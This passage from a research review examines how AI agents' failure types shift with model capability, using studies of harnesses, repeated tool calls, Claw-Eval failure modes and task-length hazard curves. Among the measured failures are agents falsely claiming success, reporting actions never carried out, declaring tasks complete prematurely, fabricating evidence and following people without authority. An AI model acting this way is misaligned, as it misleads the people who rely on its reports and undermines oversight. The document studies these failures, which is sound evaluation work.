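Models from different developers differ in more than capability. Wang and Huang (2026) remove some of that variation in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* by comparing three Qwen3.5 models, with 0.75, 1.9 and 4.7 billion parameters. Each model attempted 18 tasks that required it to produce files. The table shows each model's average score, out of 1, in four of the five harnesses tested.

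| Harness | 0.75 billion | 1.9 billion | 4.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| goose | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| OpenCode | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Mingbird | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Larger models leave work incomplete much less often. In pi, the smallest model produced all the required files on 3 of the 18 tasks, the middle one on 6 and the largest on 13. Across the whole study, which also includes a model from another family, 127 of 357 runs produced none of the required files. In 85 of those 127 runs, the program exited normally, so a harness that relied on the exit status would have recorded them as complete.

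The harness can prevent many of these failures without a larger model. Mingbird, which Wang and Huang built for small models, produced none of the required files in 6% of its runs, compared with 69% for the fifth harness, mini-swe-agent. Without Mingbird's rule that blocks repeated actions, the smallest model's score fell by 0.41, and eight of the 18 tasks ended with none of the required files. Loop detection may do little for strong agents, but it evidently prevented many of this small model's failures.

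Scores at the smallest model size are unstable, since Mingbird's average changed by as much as 0.23 across repeats of the same set-up. The largest model also ran in a more compressed form than the other two, so the models differ in more than size.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, helps explain the repetition. The experiment used six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each model saw a task in progress, then a tool call that had failed, with its error message. Gumaan compared the probability of making the same call before and after the model saw the failure:

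G = log P(call | before failure) − log P(call | after failure)

G is positive if the error message makes a repeat of the failed call less likely, and it was negative for all six models. When there were four calls to choose from, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

Gumaan gave every model the same failures. Collecting each model's own mistakes would have introduced the selection problem described earlier, because the larger models would have contributed rarer and harder ones.

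Replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement showed that 83% of the effect came from the text of the failed call, which the model tended to copy. Larger models have less of this tendency. Describing the failure without quoting the call removed 76% of the effect. Deleting the failed attempt from the record made exact repeats 2.6 times as common, because the model then received the same input that had produced the mistake.

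These results make it plausible that size alone reduces repetition and incomplete work. But the largest model in either size comparison has 4.7 billion parameters, so neither can show how far the decline continues in frontier models.

### Which rates fall

The table combines the comparisons. "Strong" means that the evidence for the direction of a trend is good within the models tested, not that the trend must continue. Most of these studies mix models from several developers, so successive releases from one developer would allow a closer comparison.

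| Failure type | Direction of its rate as models improve | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed actions | Falls | Strong for small and mid-sized models: Ranaldi and colleagues counted them directly, including within one family |
| Stopping without handing in the work | Falls | Fairly strong: two benchmarks agree, but the harness has a large effect |
| Hitting the step limit | Falls | Strong for the count, but it is mostly a symptom |
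| Repeating calls | Falls | Moderate: experiments on small models, and estimated rates for six larger ones |
| Changing unrelated files | Falls | Moderate: an exact check, but only one benchmark |
| Retrying without checking | Falls | Moderate: 16 models, with one clear exception |
| False claims of success, no hazards | Falls sharply | Strong: 16 models and no judge |
| False claims of success, with hazards | Falls, but remains common | Moderate: depends on how the researchers built the hazards |
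| Choosing the wrong tool | Probably falls | Weak: one model accounts for most of the difference |
| Omitting a needed call | No clear trend | Weak: six models and one judge |
| Calling tools in the wrong order | Rare throughout | Weak: short tasks and a narrow label |
| Misinterpreting data | Falls slightly, if at all | Weak: all five models usually failed |
| Skipping relevant evidence | No clear trend | Weak, for the same reason |
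| Finishing normally with a wrong result | Unknown | The published figures give only overlapping ranges |
| Fabricating evidence | Unknown | Its share reportedly rises, but the estimated rates show no clear trend |
| Following someone without authority | Rises, with exceptions | Moderate: stronger agents read more messages but don't follow a larger fraction of them |

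## Following failure types across model generations

Most comparisons of weak and strong models are retrospective, because both models already exist when researchers start counting failures. To make a forecast, researchers have to fit a trend to older models and write down what they expect from the next one before testing it.

Published forecasts of a new model's failures based on older models' failures are hard to find. The closest may be work by Williams and colleagues (2026), which Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) describe in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Williams and colleagues run a candidate model on a stream of user interactions before its release and estimate how often known failures occur. But they test the model whose behaviour they want to predict, so their estimates don't show whether forecasts from older models would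 work.

### Conditions for a fair test

The tasks, harness, categories and judge have to stay the same across generations so that only the model changes. Each generation needs its own gold set. Keeping the old traces also helps, because if the judge is no longer available, its replacement can relabel every generation.

The forecast has to be made before the results are seen, because trends are easy to find afterwards. Suppose 12 failure types have no real trend and their rates vary randomly over three releases. Each type has a one-in-six chance of falling twice in a row and the same chance of rising twice in a row, so about two of the 12 will seem to be steadily declining and about two steadily growing.

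### A simple model

For each failure type k, let r_k be its rate among all runs, and let c be the model's capability score:

log(r_k / (1 − r_k)) = a_k + b_k·c

The left side is the log-odds of the failure, and a_k sets how common the type is when c is 0. Each extra point of capability multiplies the odds by e^(b_k), so a negative b_k means better models fail this way less often. The capability score should come from other tasks, because otherwise the same failures would affect both sides of the equation.

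In this invented example, three older models have scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the next model has a score of 3.

| Failure type | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | b_k | Forecast for c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a failed call | 20% | 11.1% | 5.9% | −0.69 | 3.0% |
| Misreads a tool result | 12% | 11.0% | 10.0% | −0.10 | 9.2% |
| Follows someone without authority | 5% | 6.6% | 8.8% | +0.30 | 11.5% |

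A straight line through the raw rates would forecast a rate of −1.8% for repeated calls, which is impossible. Log-odds avoid this.

The forecast then has to beat two simpler ones. The first keeps every failure type's rate at its value for the latest model. The second forecasts only the overall failure rate and assumes that the rate of each type falls in proportion. If the forecast can't beat the second, knowing the failure types has added nothing to the expectation that newer models fail less.

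Even a good forecast may be hard to confirm. A rate of 3% produces about 15 cases in 500 runs, but 15 cases are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 5%. Three older models are also very few data points for checking that the trend is a straight line.

### What breaks the model

A new failure type has no history from which to estimate a_k and b_k, but researchers can estimate the chance of seeing one. The Good–Turing method does this by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the number of runs. If six types have each appeared once in 500 runs, the chance that the next run shows an unseen type is about 1.2%.

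Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if a developer checks it after every run and stops testing once the bound is low enough. On coding sessions from SWE-chat, it was tighter than bounds based on Good–Turing. But the bound applies only to the system under test. A new model can fail in new ways, so testing has to start again.

A failure type can also become more common while the overall failure rate falls. When Potts and Sudhof tested newer models on single chat messages, most warning signs became rarer, but two became more common: giving users more than they had asked for, and a general tag for malfunctions.

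If the harness changes along with the model, b_k measures both changes at once. A new judge that labels only the newest model causes a similar problem, because its stricter or looser standards will look like a change in the model. Even if the judge stays the same, its false alarms and any broken tasks can bend the line by keeping the measured rate from falling to zero.

Narrow failure types are particularly hard to follow. Huang and colleagues compared nine pairs of agents that differed only in model version or harness. Four of the pairs shared at least one narrow group of failures, compared with 26 of 181 less closely related pairs. Closely related agents seem to share narrow failures more often, but five of the nine pairs shared none, and only three of the nine compared model versions.

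The same study found 35 groups of failures in GLM-5 and six in its successor, GLM-5.2. The search for failures adapted to each agent as it went along, so these counts don't measure a decline. Huang and colleagues also ran agents on a fixed set of tasks, with 18 attempts each. This comparison is fairer, but the best agent, running Kimi K3, failed only four times, too few to sort into types.

### An obstacle that disappeared

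Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to a proper test in *Beyond End-to-End Success*. They settled the tasks, harness and analysis plan before repeating an experiment on a newer model, but they didn't forecast the result.

In the main task, a security agent explores a small simulated network. It has to find a generated value, carry out a sequence of other actions, then use the value to get the final result. This tests whether the agent can retain information and reuse it later. Checkpoints record how far each run gets. A run reaches a checkpoint only if the trace contains the evidence for it, such as the value in a command's output.

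Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 5 of 15 runs. Nine of its ten failures were not memory failures, because it never encountered the value it was supposed to retain. It completed five of the six runs in which it did encounter the value.

The traces suggested a reason. The agent kept trying to log in through SSH, a protocol for remote access, when it should have explored the web services first. To test this explanation, the researchers ran 92 new versions of the task three times each, once with a hint, once with a placebo and once with no message. The hint listed which services used the web protocol HTTP and which used SSH. The placebo was a message of the same length with no useful information.

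Across 87 usable pairs of runs, the agent saw the value 95.4% of the time with the hint and 65.5% with the placebo. The results differed in 32 pairs, and the hint did better in 29 of them. This is strong evidence that confusion about the protocols was a cause of failure for this model.

The researchers then gave Gemini 3.7 Flash the same tasks and messages. This time the hint did harm. The agent saw the value in 79.1% of runs with the hint and 98.9% with the placebo. The placebo runs show how the failures had moved:

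| Result with the placebo | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Never saw the value | 34% | 1% |
| Saw the value but failed later | 1% | 55% |
| Completed the task | 64% | 44% |

A trend fitted to older models would almost certainly have missed this increase in late failures. Very little of the increase came from more runs reaching the later steps. If the newer model had handled those steps as well as the older one, late failures would have affected about 2% of its runs.

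Oddly, the newer model completed fewer tasks overall, and Shao and colleagues do not determine why. The harness may have contributed. It kept the limits from the earlier experiment, including a maximum of 1,024 tokens per response, which could hurt a model that writes longer responses. If so, a higher limit might prevent the late failures.

Another of their tasks, which tests whether an agent recovers when its preferred strategy is blocked, had the opposite problem. The strategy is blocked in two of the task's three versions, but the two Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in all 30 runs across all three, so there were no failures from which to fit a trend.

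### Tasks that newer models pass only sometimes

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in the same harness on *Claw-Eval*, a set of 300 tasks. Their analysis of failure types covers 161 tasks that involve services such as email and calendars. Each model attempted each task three times, and all three attempts failed in 648 of the 2,254 model-task pairs.

The researchers read 100 failed traces and agreed on eight failure modes. Gemini 3.1 Pro then assigned exactly one mode to each of the 648 pairs. The last column shows each mode's share multiplied by the 28.7% of pairs that failed every time.

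| Failure mode | Meaning | Share of the 648 | Rate among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information gathering | Acts on an assumption without reading the data supplied | 21.9% | 6.3% |
| Wrong argument values | Makes a valid call with a wrong value, such as the wrong recipient | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| Quality gap | Follows the right procedure but delivers inadequate content | 17.6% | 5.1% |
| Instruction misunderstanding | Solves a different task or ignores a constraint | 15.6% | 4.5% |
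| Premature termination | Declares the task complete without attempting required steps | 14.2% | 4.1% |
| Error recovery failure | Never gets past a tool error | 8.2% | 2.4% |
| Hallucinated success | Reports an action that it never carried out | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| Wrong tool choice | Picks a tool that can't do the job | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Agents now rarely choose the wrong tool and more often fail because they use the right one without enough information. In one task, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people named Zhang. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on all three attempts because they picked a Zhang without asking which one was meant.

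The low figure for hallucinated success seems to conflict with Lia and Dipta's finding that agents claim success in most of their failed runs. The difference probably arises because each pair gets only one label. If an agent emails the wrong Zhang and then reports success, the judge can record the wrong recipient and leave out the false report.

The shares pool all 14 models, so they can't show how failures change with capability. Judging by the published pass rates, the weakest model, Nemotron 3 Super, contributed about 105 of the 648 pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 contributed about 31.

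Ye and colleagues also ran three later releases on the same tasks:

| Older and newer model | Never passed | Passed once or twice | Passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → 4.8 | 19% → 9% | 10% → 16% | 71% → 75% |
| GLM-5 Turbo → GLM-5.2 | 26% → 17% | 17% → 17% | 57% → 66% |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% → 16% | 16% → 21% | 60% → 63% |

The middle column shows the gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time. It grew by about six percentage points for Claude and GPT, but by only 0.6 points, or one task, for GLM. Of the tasks they didn't solve every time, the newer models solved more than half at least once, compared with 34% to 39% for the older models. The eight failure modes don't cover these inconsistently solved tasks, so they leave out a growing share of the remaining failures.

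A wider gap may reflect newer models' progress on hard tasks rather than a loss of consistency. If an agent passes a task with probability p on each attempt, the chance of a mixed result in three attempts is 3p(1 − p), which is 27% when p is 0.1, 75% when p is 0.5, and 27% again when p is 0.9. A task that the agent used to fail almost every time widens the gap when the agent starts passing it about half the time, then narrows the gap as the agent comes to pass it almost every time. The trend in these three families may therefore reverse.

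Agents also become less consistent when their environment has faults. When the researchers made tool calls fail or stall at random, agents still passed most of the same tasks at least once, but the share they passed every time fell by up to 24 percentage points.

### Why longer tasks fail more often

As models improve, people give them longer tasks, so a forecast must also account for how failure depends on task length. The simplest theory is that an agent has a constant chance of failing per unit of task length. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this to explain results from METR, an organisation that measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. Under this theory, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

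The idea extends naturally to failure types. Suppose type k strikes at a constant rate h_k, and the rates of all types add up to h. On a task of length t, the chance that type k ends the run is

(h_k / h) · (1 − e^(−h·t))

The first factor is the type's share of failures, which doesn't depend on task length. The mix of failures also stays the same if a stronger model cuts every h_k by the same proportion. If the chance of failure were constant, the mix would be fairly easy to forecast.

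Ord gave up the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

The chance of failure per minute is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is below 1. Hamilton estimated κ to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and 0.37 for people. Newer models had better values of λ, which lowers the chance of failure at every point, but κ hardly changed. Ord had been quite sure that Claude Opus 4.5 would have a more human-like κ, but the estimate showed that it didn't.

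*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes a different explanation, which treats a task like a chess opponent and its length like the opponent's strength. In the simplest version, an agent's chance of succeeding at a task of length t is H / (H + t), where H is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In this explanation, long tasks are harder in themselves, rather than being a series of easy steps with more chances to make a mistake.

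The table compares the three theories for an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks.

| Task length | Constant chance of failure | Falling chance (κ = 0.6) | Length as difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% | 86% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The last two theories give similar results for long tasks, so they can't easily be told apart by success rates alone. The choice between them matters more where users need high reliability. Ord reports that the tasks an agent can complete 99% of the time are a twentieth as long under Hamilton's curve as under METR's, and that neither curve clearly fits the data better.

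Hamilton's result is also indirect, because it comes from success rates on tasks of different lengths rather than from the times at which runs failed. If agents are more likely to fail in any given minute on some tasks than on others, pooling the results can make the chance of failure appear to fall over time even when it is constant within each task.

In half of the failed command-line runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the decisive error came by step 7, which fits a chance of failure that starts high and falls. Rahman and colleagues found that the mix of errors also changes within a run. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. Many later errors result from the first one, so longer runs could make faulty actions look more important even if the first mistakes stayed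 the same.

There are at least five possible reasons why long tasks are harder, and each would produce different failures:

| Possible reason | Failures to expect on long tasks | What might reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is vaguer and needs judgement | Work that runs but isn't what the user wanted | Better judgement or clearer instructions |
| The task needs specialist knowledge | Wrong methods and missed conventions | A more knowledgeable model |
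| More steps leave more room for random slips | Isolated errors of many kinds | Checks and retries |
| The run becomes unlike the model's training, and its own mistakes fill the context | Repetition and copied errors | Training on long runs, or a harness that clears the context |
| The agent has to manage its time and effort | Step limits and persistence with a failing approach | Better planning, or a harness that shows what remains |

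The falling chance of failure is evidence against simple versions of the third and fourth reasons, because random slips should keep the risk constant and accumulating mistakes should raise it. Both may still contribute, though. For example, Gumaan's small models became more likely to repeat a call after it had failed.

### Consistent and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) look at a different property of errors in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, to see whether they went wrong in the same way each time. They then split the error into two parts:

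error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, as when it always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The paper calls the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

The random share of error rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in all the models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. It was also higher in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, but the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone seems unlikely to eliminate random errors.

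For coding agents, the measure is closely tied to how often they succeed. The researchers score each attempt by which software tests it passes. If a test passes in a fraction p of attempts, its error is 1 − p, which splits into (1 − p)² of squared bias and p(1 − p) of variance. Variance's share of the error is therefore p. If an agent improves from never passing a test to passing it half the time, it goes from 0% to 50% "incoherent". A more random mix of errors can thus be a sign of progress, like the wider gap in Claw-Eval. This problem has less effect on the comparison between longer and shorter attempts, because their success rates were similar.

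In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM objects that the paper shifts between this technical definition of "incoherent" and the word's ordinary meaning. In the replies, one of the paper's researchers agreed that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. Sohl-Dickstein, another researcher on the paper, admitted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy but defended the main findings. He considers the link with task length extremely robust, and says that more intelligent models' errors on fixed tasks are not consistently less random.

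*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* questions the link with length. A long argument can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one, whichever model writes it, so the pattern might come from the questions rather than the models. This objection is reasonable for the multiple-choice results but applies less obviously to the coding tasks.

A more serious limitation for forecasting is that "random" is not a failure type. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes. Researchers could connect the measure to failure types by labelling every attempt at a task separately. The same label on every attempt suggests a consistent weakness, while a different label each time suggests chance. Ye and colleagues gave one label to three failed attempts,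 so their labels can't distinguish between the two.

### Better models or better systems

Hamilton's fit offers evidence both for and against Cemri and colleagues' conjecture that better models alone won't remove the failures in MAST. Newer models fail less at every task length, but κ, which describes the shape of the decline in success as tasks get longer, has hardly changed. Nobody has shown that a redesigned harness would bring κ closer to the human value.

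Of the five possible reasons, a lack of specialist knowledge mainly calls for a better model, while a harness can help with slips, cluttered context and poor use of time. Better design can also help with random errors. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. But an agent can't average its actions this way once it has sent an email or deleted a file.

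The fixed-harness results are harder to reconcile with a strong version of the conjecture. In Claw-Eval, newer releases on balance passed at least a third of the tasks their predecessors had never passed, without any redesign. Gemini 3.7 Flash had almost none of its predecessor's trouble finding the value. But both studies tested single agents, while MAST describes teams, whose coordination failures may be harder to eliminate.

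A direct test would run old and new models in both the original system and a redesigned one. The forecasting model then needs two more terms, with s equal to 0 for the original design and 1 for the new one:

log(r_k / (1 − r_k)) = a_k + b_k·c + d_k·s + g_k·c·s

The conjecture predicts that b_k is close to zero for MAST's failure types, so better models make little difference in the original system. If redesign helps, d_k is negative. The last term allows the benefit of a redesign to depend on the model, and the security experiment suggests this term is needed. A hint that corrected many of Gemini 2.5 Flash's failed runs made Gemini 3.7 Flash more likely to miss the value, so developers would need to retest even a proven fix with each new model.
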